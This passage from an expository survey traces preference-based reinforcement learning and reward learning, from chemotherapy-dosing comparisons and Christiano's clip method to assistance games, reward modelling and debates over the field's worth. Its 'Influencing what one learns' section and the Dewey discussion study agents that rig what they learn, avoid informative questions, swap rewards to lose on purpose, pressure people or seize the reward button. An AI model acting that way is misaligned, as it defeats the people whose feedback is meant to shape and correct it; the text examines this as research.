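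Fürnkranz and colleagues kept the simulation but replaced the scores with rules for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives one and dies under the other, the first is better. If the patient dies under both, the two are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one is at least as good as the other only if its highest toxicity is no greater and its final tumour is no larger. They are also incomparable if one is less toxic and the other leaves a smaller tumour.

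The program learns by label ranking, with the patient's condition as the case and four possible doses as the labels. To compare two doses, it simulates ten pairs of treatments that begin with different doses and then follow its current policy. It records a preference if one dose wins significantly more often. It then trains a model on these preferences, adopts the top-ranked dose for each condition as its new policy, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

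Training on rankings also wastes less data than training on examples of the single best action. In a separate task, balancing a pendulum upright using nine possible actions, one action was clearly better than all the others in only 27 per cent of the sampled states. In 78 per cent, at least one action was clearly better than another, which is enough to train a ranking.

After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the program was tested on 200 new ones. Giving every patient the same fixed dose produced either more toxicity or larger tumours, depending on the dose. The learned policy balanced toxicity and tumour size better than any random mixture of fixed doses, and its patients were less likely to die than those under the other policies tested.

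The example shows that a program can learn a reasonable treatment policy without a numerical penalty for death. But no doctor supplied any of the comparisons, and counting wins is itself a way of making trade-offs. Suppose one dose kills 5 per cent of patients and leaves the other 95 per cent slightly better off on both measures than a safe dose would. It wins about 95 per cent of the pairs, so the program will usually choose it. Such a conflict is unlikely in this simulation, where improving on the two measures also reduces the risk of death. When the conflict does occur, a reward of −60 for death is arbitrary but at least gives doctors a number to dispute.

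### What a program can learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning that uses comparisons instead of numerical rewards became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. Wirth and colleagues divide its methods by whether they learn a policy, a preference model or a utility function.

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli learned a policy directly from an expert's preferences between trajectories. Their program gives each possible policy a probability, which rises if the policy tends to produce trajectories closer to those the expert preferred than to those they rejected. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define for many tasks. Other researchers ranked policies by asking experts to compare the trajectories the policies produce, but each new pair of policies needs new comparisons.

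A preference model, like the one the chemotherapy program learned, predicts which of two actions is better in a given state. For the shopkeeper's robot, it might predict that at a certain corner, turning left is better than turning right, and turning right is better than going straight. The robot can act on this ranking immediately, but the ranking contains no numbers that the robot could add up to compare two journeys.

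A utility function can score whole trips, as in the work of Akrour and colleagues, or single steps. It can also score each street corner by how well things will go from there if the robot acts well, much as values do in reinforcement learning. Only a utility for single steps is a reward function in the strict sense, and Wirth and colleagues give two reasons to prefer it. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can use it directly, and it transfers easily to new settings because it does not depend on how the environment works or on what the agent will do next.

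The survey nevertheless calls this function a utility rather than a reward, partly because it may change during training as the expert answers more questions, and partly because the expert may judge by something that no Markov reward can express. The program then has no true reward function to recover, and needs only a function that leads to the same best policy.

To get rewards for single steps, a program has to work out which parts of a trajectory made the expert prefer it. According to the survey, this is especially hard if two trajectories start in different places, because the expert may have preferred one for its starting point rather than for what the agent did.

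### A reward function from short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied reward learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies as large neural networks. Such agents may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the reward, so that a person had to judge only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. Three processes run at the same time:

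- The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
- The program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
- The program adjusts the reward network to fit all the comparisons so far.

The third process uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of the predicted rewards in a clip as its score. If the sums for two clips are R₁ and R₂, then

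P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The loss for each answer is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave that answer, and training reduces the total loss. If the person calls the clips equally good, the loss is the average of the losses for preferring each clip.

For example, suppose the shopkeeper prefers a clip with two quiet blocks and one crowded one to a clip with one quiet block and two crowded ones. If the network starts with a reward of 0 for every block, it gives this answer a probability of 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69. Training pushes up the reward of each step in the preferred clip and pushes down the reward of each step in the other by the same amount. One quiet and one crowded block occur in both clips, so their effects cancel, and training raises the reward for a quiet block and lowers it for a crowded one. If these rewards reach 0.5 and −0.5,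 the probability rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. The network has divided the credit for a clip among its steps using only the shopkeeper's comparison of whole clips.

This method would also raise the reward for anything else that happened to appear in the preferred clip, such as sunshine, and only further comparisons can correct that.

People sometimes give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. If the sums for two clips differ by 10, a mistaken answer would produce a loss of 10 without this assumption but about 3 with it, so a single mistake has less influence on the network.

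To choose which pairs of clips to show, the program trains three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. It starts with ten times as many pairs as it needs and picks those for which the networks' predictions differ most. The agent's reward is the average of the three networks' rescaled predictions. The researchers would have preferred to choose pairs by their expected value of information, as Akrour and colleagues had done, and called their rule a crude approximation. In some tasks, the rule worked less well than picking pairs at random.

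| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Varied from better than training on the true reward, in Enduro, to failing to beat the first level, in Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
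| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |

The last three behaviours best illustrate the method's purpose, because they had no reward function. The researchers gave the feedback for these themselves, spending less than an hour on the backflip. For most of the other tasks they hired contractors, who needed three to five seconds per answer. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment. Because these costs were similar, asking fewer questions would no longer save much.

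For the standard tasks, the researchers report only one training run with human feedback, so the results do not show how much depended on luck. They ran more experiments with simulated answers calculated from the true reward, which showed that people need to keep answering questions throughout training. When the program collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Its behaviour had changed since the early clips, and the reward network had captured only part of the goal.

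Comparisons were also more useful than scores in some tasks. On the robot tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained to predict the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. People also found it easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

### Do people compare summed rewards?

The formula assumes that people compare clips by the rewards within them and ignore what will happen next. Suppose one clip shows the robot walking two quiet blocks along the canal path from the depot towards the customer, and another shows it walking the same two blocks back. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

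Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from there. The depot has a value of −6, and the point two blocks along the canal path has a value of −4. The regret of the first clip is therefore −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, because the robot made no mistake. The regret of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the shopkeeper prefers the first clip.

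If outcomes involve chance, the regret of an action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the expected loss from taking it instead of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, so it has positive regret even if the ticket wins and the summed reward is very high. Chess commentators similarly mark moves and positions separately. As Fürnkranz and colleagues had noted, a move may be excellent because it is the only one that avoids disaster, and still lead to a poor position.

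The two models agree when each action has only one possible outcome and both trajectories run from the same start to the end of the task. They therefore agree about the shopkeeper's three complete routes. They disagree when researchers cut trajectories into clips, as Christiano and colleagues did to get more answers from each hour of a person's time.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people's choices in a delivery game. A van moves around a grid of 100 squares, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses one or two points per move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught people these rules as dollar amounts and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

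The summed-reward model had an average loss of 0.62, equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 54 per cent. The regret model's loss was 0.57, or about 57 per cent, and a coin toss would score 0.69, or 50 per cent. The regret model did better, but still left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. More direct evidence came from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. They would have no reason to do this if they looked only at the rewards inside the clips.

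The researchers then learned a reward function with each model and trained a policy on it. Both models always led to nearly optimal policies with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with 18 to 90. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that data it did worse than moving at random. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions. The participants knew the reward function and could see the whole map, but people are less likely to recognize good decisions in an unfamiliar task. The regret model is also harder to use because the program has to estimate optimal values for every reward function it considers.

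Regret also avoids a problem with tasks that can end early. In these tasks, adding a constant to every step's reward can determine whether the agent should finish quickly or keep going forever, even though the constant cancels out when comparing clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason: an ending can give away information about the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model failed badly on tasks with early endings unless they added a special fix.

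### An advantage function in place of a reward

If people really do compare regret, it is surprising that the usual method works so well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and several of the same colleagues offer an explanation. Both models have the form

log-odds of preferring clip 1 = (sum of g over clip 1) − (sum of g over clip 2)

The function g is the reward in the summed-reward model and the advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), in the regret model. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The usual program fits g to the answers. If the answers come from regret, the program learns the advantage function, which the agent then uses as a reward.

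For the robot on the canal path, each block towards the customer has an advantage of 0, and each block back towards the depot has an advantage of −2. An agent that maximizes the sum of these numbers still goes to the customer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. For a given environment and starting state, replacing the reward with the advantage changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

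The mistake matters if the task changes. If the robot had to visit a new customer near the depot, the original rewards for quiet blocks, crowded blocks and crossings would still apply, but the advantages would penalize each block towards the depot and so push the robot towards the old customer's house. One reason Wirth and colleagues had given for learning a reward was that it transfers easily to new settings, which a learned advantage function does not.

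Marklund and Van Roy also criticize the regret model for assuming that people have correct beliefs about the environment. Suppose the shopkeeper wrongly thinks that a dead-end lane is a short cut, and prefers clips in which the robot heads for it. A program that has the correct map and treats the shopkeeper as having it too will infer that the shopkeeper likes the lane for its own sake. This is a serious objection if the machine is supposed to help people who have less information than it has.

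Their alternative is to score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = sum of rewards + V(end)

V is now the person's own estimate of how things will go after the clip ends, which may be wrong. The program learns the rewards and V together, and can separate them because a reward counts at every step the robot takes, while V counts only for the place where the clip stops. The shopkeeper's mistake about the lane should then appear in V and leave the rewards correct.

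Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express what the person wants. The second is that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using the same picture of the future for both, in which early steps affect later events only temporarily. The second assumption seems to exclude irreversible outcomes such as a patient's death, although the researchers show that adding imaginary states to the model can accommodate some preferences that violate it.

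They also compare what happens when the program assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether the program is certain to learn a reward function that matches what the person wants, given unlimited data.

| How the person compares clips | Program assumes summed reward | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
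| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

For the two rows on regret, the program also needs an accurate model of the environment, and a "yes" means only that the learned reward ranks policies correctly in that environment.

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, but it can require a lot of data. In a simulation on a grid of only 25 squares, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. It did recover the same reward function from two simulated people with different beliefs, one of whom thought that a robot leaving one side of the grid would reappear on the other. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V then cancels out.

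These simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment is not evidence that real people do. The two models sometimes make opposite predictions. Suppose one clip shows the robot starting a block from the customer's house and walking one quiet block in the wrong direction, and another shows it leaving the depot and walking one block along the canal path. If the shopkeeper's beliefs are correct, the bootstrapped returns are −1 − 2 = −3 and −1 − 5 = −6, so the shopkeeper should prefer the first clip, because it ends closer to the house. The regrets are 2 and 0, so the regret model predicts a preference for the second. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would allow for both ways of choosing.

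### Three overlapping names

In a preliminary survey in 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that it was "still unclear what exactly preference learning is" and how it related to other kinds of reinforcement learning. The later names overlap because they describe different parts of the process. In "preference-based reinforcement learning", the evidence must be comparisons. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, the evidence must come from people. "Reward learning" refers to what the program learns.

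| Method | Evidence | What it learns | Preference-based? | RLHF? | Reward learning, strictly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | A trainer's scores | A predicted score for each action | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | An expert's rankings | A utility for whole attempts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemotherapy program | Comparisons by fixed rules | A ranking of doses | Yes | No | No |
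| Christiano and colleagues | People's comparisons of clips | A reward for each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | A reward for each step | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

TAMER is a disputed case because Knox and Stone describe its agent as modelling the person's "reward function", and Christiano and colleagues agree that it learns one. But the agent never adds up the predicted scores, so they work more like advantages than like rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is disputed because a demonstration can count as an implicit comparison. Wirth and colleagues suggest treating the demonstrated trajectory as preferred to all others, which lets the same algorithms learn from either demonstrations or comparisons. They still treat the two fields as separate because in inverse reinforcement learning nobody judges the agent's own attempts, so the agent can't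 use such judgements to improve on the expert.

The work of Christiano and colleagues fits all three names. They place it among "reward learning methods" and call the stage at which people compare clips "preference elicitation". However, the regret model casts doubt on the last entry in their row. If people judge clips by the quality of the agent's decisions, the same program with the same loss learns an advantage function. "Reward learning" then describes how the agent uses the result but not what the program learned.

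## From 2011: alignment researchers take up reward learning and dispute its worth

Engineers first built systems that learned rewards from people because they could not write down what they wanted from a driving program or a swarm of robots. In the 2010s, a small group of researchers began to see the same difficulty as a danger, because an AI system much more capable than people could do great harm if its goal was badly written, and nobody knew how to write a good one. The obvious alternative was for the system to learn its goal from people. This work belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to get an AI system to do what a person or institution wants.

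### Value learning

Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. According to the LessWrong page *Value Learning*, he began by arguing against plain reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner's goal is to collect reward, which is not the same as doing what people want. If people press a button to reward good work, a clever enough agent has as much reason to seize the button as to do the work.

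Dewey's agent tries instead to satisfy a utility function that it does not yet know. A second LessWrong page, *value learners and wireheading*, sets out the rules. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates from its history of actions and observations. It considers every history h that might follow an action, and picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | action) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

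P(h | action) is the probability of the history, and P(U | h) is the probability the agent would then give to the utility function U.

Suppose the shopkeeper's robot can leave a parcel at the front door or in the back yard, and gives each place a 50% chance of being the one the customer wants. The right place earns 10 points, the wrong place earns 0, and ringing the bell to ask loses 1. Guessing earns 5 points on average and asking earns 9, so the robot rings the bell, although nobody programmed it to ask questions.

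The formula doesn't specify what should count as evidence about U. *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares's 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from the body. The system could experiment on people against their will and still be acting as programmed, because nothing in the task's wording rules that out. The report discusses learning values from labelled examples instead, and lists open problems with that approach. One of them affected the robot that walked through the flower beds, whose examples covered only the situations somebody had thought to include.

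### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to supply the missing evidence, because a machine could watch people, infer their reward function and maximize it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object that a robot watching someone in the morning would learn that coffee is rewarding and seek it for itself, which nobody wants. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead, for example by bringing them coffee.

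A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if the robot were not there. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask what the buttons do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the situation as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. The game begins with a random draw of a parameter θ, which fixes the reward function. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both then act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to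 learn.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. A robot that expects experts to behave this way would conclude only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, even though 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 but shows the robot that the two items are worth nearly the same. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever 1 + 50 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

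Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best evidence, even for a robot that expects them. The researchers tested this in grid simulations with 500 random reward functions and a robot that used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method. A simulated expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. A simulated teacher also visited other good squares, and the robot learned a more accurate reward function from the teacher than it did from the expert and chose better actions.

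Solving the game takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, the model Boutilier used for interviews, but a plan has to specify what the person would do for every possible θ, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for people who are not fully rational.

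A more basic problem is that the best pair of policies works only if both players follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to do so. Someone who makes one paperclip and one staple on a whim, without knowing what that choice signals, will get 50 of each.

### Reward modelling as a research programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a more practical approach: scaling up the method that Christiano, Leike and others had used on Atari games. They divided the problem in two. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. Unlike the robot in the assistance game, the agent does not reason about what the user might want.

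Separating the reward model from the policy lets engineers ask which is at fault when something goes wrong, and replace the agent with a better one without collecting the feedback again.

The programme assumes first that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has worked for other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents for tasks they could not do themselves. This assumption fails for a yes-or-no answer alone, which is as hard to check as to give, but an explanation of the answer is usually easier to check than to write. For work too complex for one person to judge, the researchers suggest training one agent to help people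 evaluate the next.

They also argue that a suitable reward function must exist. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if it has behaved acceptably throughout its history so far. An agent that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably, as long as acceptable behaviour is possible. The argument is sound, but it does not show that anyone's feedback would identify this reward function. The reward also depends on the whole history, so it is not a Markov reward.

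Leike and colleagues present all this as a research direction with no guarantee of success. They consider one agent with one user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

### Every signal as a choice

By 2020, researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and several other signals, with a separate method for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat them all as choices. Whatever a person does, they could have done something else, and they probably did what they thought would lead to better behaviour by the robot. The formula is

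P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ξ)]) / Σ_c′ exp(β · E[r(ξ′)])

C is the set of options, c is the one the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A "grounding" function translates each option into robot behaviour, turning c into the trajectory ξ and c′ into the trajectory ξ′. The function r scores a whole trajectory, so it acts as a return. If an option could stand for several trajectories, E averages their scores. The number β, like α in Ramachandran and Amir's method, measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

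With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with more it is Luce's rule. Jeon and colleagues add a way to specify the options and the grounding for signals that do not look like choices.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
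| Pushing the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
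| State of a room | Every state people could have left it in | The earlier actions that could have produced that state |

The options matter even when the signal seems clear. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A robot that considers the other possible instructions can infer that the person doesn't want it to stand still. The last row covers evidence people leave unintentionally. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

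Two kinds of feedback could correct the robot that tramples flower beds. Suppose its software considers two possibilities: crossing a bed either leaves the reward unchanged or lowers it by 6. It gives the second a probability of only 10 per cent. Let β be 1.

The shopkeeper first compares two clips that start and end in the same places. In one, the robot crosses a bed. In the other, it goes around the bed through two extra quiet blocks, for a total penalty of 2. The shopkeeper prefers the second clip. If crossing a bed carries no penalty, the probability of this answer is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)), or 12 per cent. If the penalty is 6, the probability is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−6)), or 98 per cent. The answer therefore raises the probability that crossing a bed carries the penalty of 6 from 10 to 48 per cent.

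The next day the robot is about to cross a bed to make a delivery worth 3, and the shopkeeper switches it off. What the robot has already done counts equally towards both options, so it cancels out. Staying still scores 0. Carrying on scores 3 if there is no penalty for crossing a bed, and −3 if the penalty is 6. The probability that the shopkeeper switches the robot off is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or 5 per cent, if there is no penalty, and 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 95 per cent, if the penalty is 6. If the two signals are independent once the reward is fixed, the software can multiply their probabilities, and the probability it assigns to the penalty of 6 reaches 95 per cent. The robot can use what it has learned in other gardens, even though the shopkeeper only meant to save the flowers in this one.

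The formula also lets a robot choose which kind of feedback to request, by estimating which would provide the most information about the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later for fine adjustments. A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also informative, because someone who turns the robot off has decided that a gentle push was not enough.

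This framework makes "preference learning" and "reward learning" almost interchangeable, because it treats any act that carries information about the reward as a preference between trajectories. It also inherits the problems of reading preferences from choices. If the shopkeeper switches the robot off because its motor is too noisy, the software will attribute the shutdown to the flower bed. The robot also has to guess which options the person had, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward, a problem described in another LessWrong post, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*. For example, if a courier takes the crowded high street because the canal gate is locked, a robot that assumes the gate was open will infer that the courier likes crowds. Similarly, leaving the robot switched on doesn't show approval if nobody was watching it.

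Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They add that letting users reshape the reward takes control away from designers, which may suit a household robot but not a self-driving car.

### Influencing what one learns

A machine that acts while it learns what people want can also influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied when agents would manipulate the values they were supposed to learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed a general theory of the problem. Their agent, like Dewey's, scores its plans using the reward function it expects to have learned by the end.

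Their example is a child who decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor brings a reward of 1 if medicine is. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because her answer leads to the higher reward. The child learns nothing from asking, since choosing the parent also chose the answer. Even with a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because the remaining reward of 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

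Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For example, a child who knows that their parents agree, but not on what, can discover such a fact by asking either one.

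A process can avoid being riggable and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable by the definition. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

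The researchers tested the career example on a grid of twelve squares. Money and a stethoscope are each one step from the start, in different directions. The father is also one step away, the mother is two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a "counterfactual" agent. The counterfactual agent's reward, which the researchers counted as correct, is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, whether or not it does.

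| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
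| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it can predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. The money is worth half of 10 while the agent is unsure, and nothing once a parent says "doctor".

The experiment shows that an agent can behave this way without malice or special cleverness, as long as its score depends on what it ends up learning. These agents learned by trial and error over many episodes in a tiny world, so the experiment does not show how often larger systems would do the same.

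The counterfactual remedy works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that what the person would have written. But designers have to define the process fully in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues say the process will almost certainly be riggable if people can change it while the agent is running. Yet Christiano and colleagues had found that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

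The assistance game avoids rigging in principle, because θ is drawn at random before play begins and the robot can learn it but not change it. But the robot's estimate of θ is only as good as its model of the person. If the robot treats answers given under pressure as sincere, it can still pressure people into answers that lead it to the wrong reward.

### Is the work worth doing?

Critch's 2020 overview, which defined preference learning, also rated ten research areas, most importantly for "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks as serious as human extinction. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10, the joint lowest score. Interpretability, the study of how to make AI systems' reasoning understandable, got 8, and computational social choice, which studies algorithms for group decisions, got 7.

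Critch accepts that preference learning helps with alignment. He objects that researchers usually study alignment between one person and one machine, whereas he expects the hardest risks to come from many people and many machines interacting. He also thinks companies will do the work anyway, and that its most likely use is to model consumers just well enough to make products they will use and advertisements they will click on. Progress would then bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He still gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value, because a machine that does good things for people will probably have to understand what is good for them.

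Several researchers replied in the comments. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from clips, argued that alignment directly reduces the risk that AI systems much more competent than people will pursue things nobody wants, because it lets developers control what their systems try to do. He added that people could use aligned systems to set up firms, governments and agreements that represent many interests.

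Critch answered that giving each person more power does not automatically make society safer, and may speed up its conflicts. He wants systems built from the start to fit into society, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumes that a company waits until its system reaches a fixed standard of reliability, so better research brings the release forward without making the released system any safer. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so research that makes reliability easier to achieve leads to more reliable products. They were discussing research on robustness, but Critch's case against preference learning depends on the same assumption. Neither offered data, and companies' practices probably differ between industries. A commenter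 called Nisan suggested that companies might release systems with slipshod alignment, good enough to pass an internal review but not to prevent a catastrophe. If so, companies would lack a commercial incentive to do all the research needed for safety.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the work was useful even by Critch's own standard. Critch values research that prepares for future demands from governments and the public. Shah expects many of these demands to be for AI systems with properties that people can recognise but not define, such as fairness. Engineers could collect examples of behaviour with and without such a property, then use reward learning methods to train systems to have it. This is a strong reply because it does not depend on who is right about the sources of risk. However, it supports the methods more than the study of any individual's preferences, and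 Shah was less enthusiastic about papers on such preferences.

In 2025, Joar Skalse, who has proved several theorems about what reward learning can recover, argued instead that specifying goals is one of the core problems of AI safety and that much of it is open to mathematical proof. If that is right, Critch's point about industry is weaker, because a company can sell a product whose reward model works well in tests and has less reason to pay for a proof of when such models must fail.

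Critch also rated how neglected each area was, and gave preference learning 5 out of 10 for 2015, 1 for 2020 and a predicted 0 for 2030. He forecast that preference learning would move to any method that displaced reinforcement learning, which implies that learned preferences take the form of a reward function only while reinforcement learning is popular. The field's history supports this, since researchers modelled preferences in taste tests, medical decisions and search engines before anyone used them to train an agent.

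### Are preferences the right target?

Critch questioned whether preference learning would make the world safer, but not whether a machine should follow the preferences of the person it serves. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton questioned the latter in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. A utility function records that someone ranks A above B but leaves out the reasons, and it cannot represent values that a person is unable to weigh against each other, such as those involved in choosing between the pyramids and the giant panda. They also reject the idea that a machine should simply maximize the combined preferences of everyone it affects.

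They propose instead to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A human courier does not open customers' parcels, even if the shopkeeper would like to know what rival shops are sending. On this view, the robot should follow the same rule because it is doing a courier's job, regardless of which reward function best fits the shopkeeper's choices.

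One reply is that somebody still has to express the standards in a form a machine can use. "Do not open parcels" is easy to program, but "treat customers considerately" is not, and a machine may have to be taught it in practice by asking people which of two deliveries was more considerate. William_S, a commenter on Critch's post, had similarly argued that fairness was too complicated for a simple formula, so machines would have to learn it. Reward learning could then still be used as a method, but it would rely on judgements about a standard instead of judgements about what somebody would like.

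This answers only part of the objection. If people disagree about what consideration requires, pooling their answers can hide the disagreement, as it did for the two tasters of pork, and somebody still has to decide whose judgements to collect. Leike and colleagues set that question aside in 2018, and improving the reward model does not settle it.

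## 2019 to 2026: which preferences a reward can express and which rewards data can reveal

Most work on learning rewards from people assumes that a person's preferences can serve as a reward function, but sometimes no reward function matches them. In other cases a great many match, and the data are not enough to identify the right one, which is a failure of identifiability. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers proved theorems about both problems and about what a learner learns when the preferences come from many people.

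### The reward hypothesis

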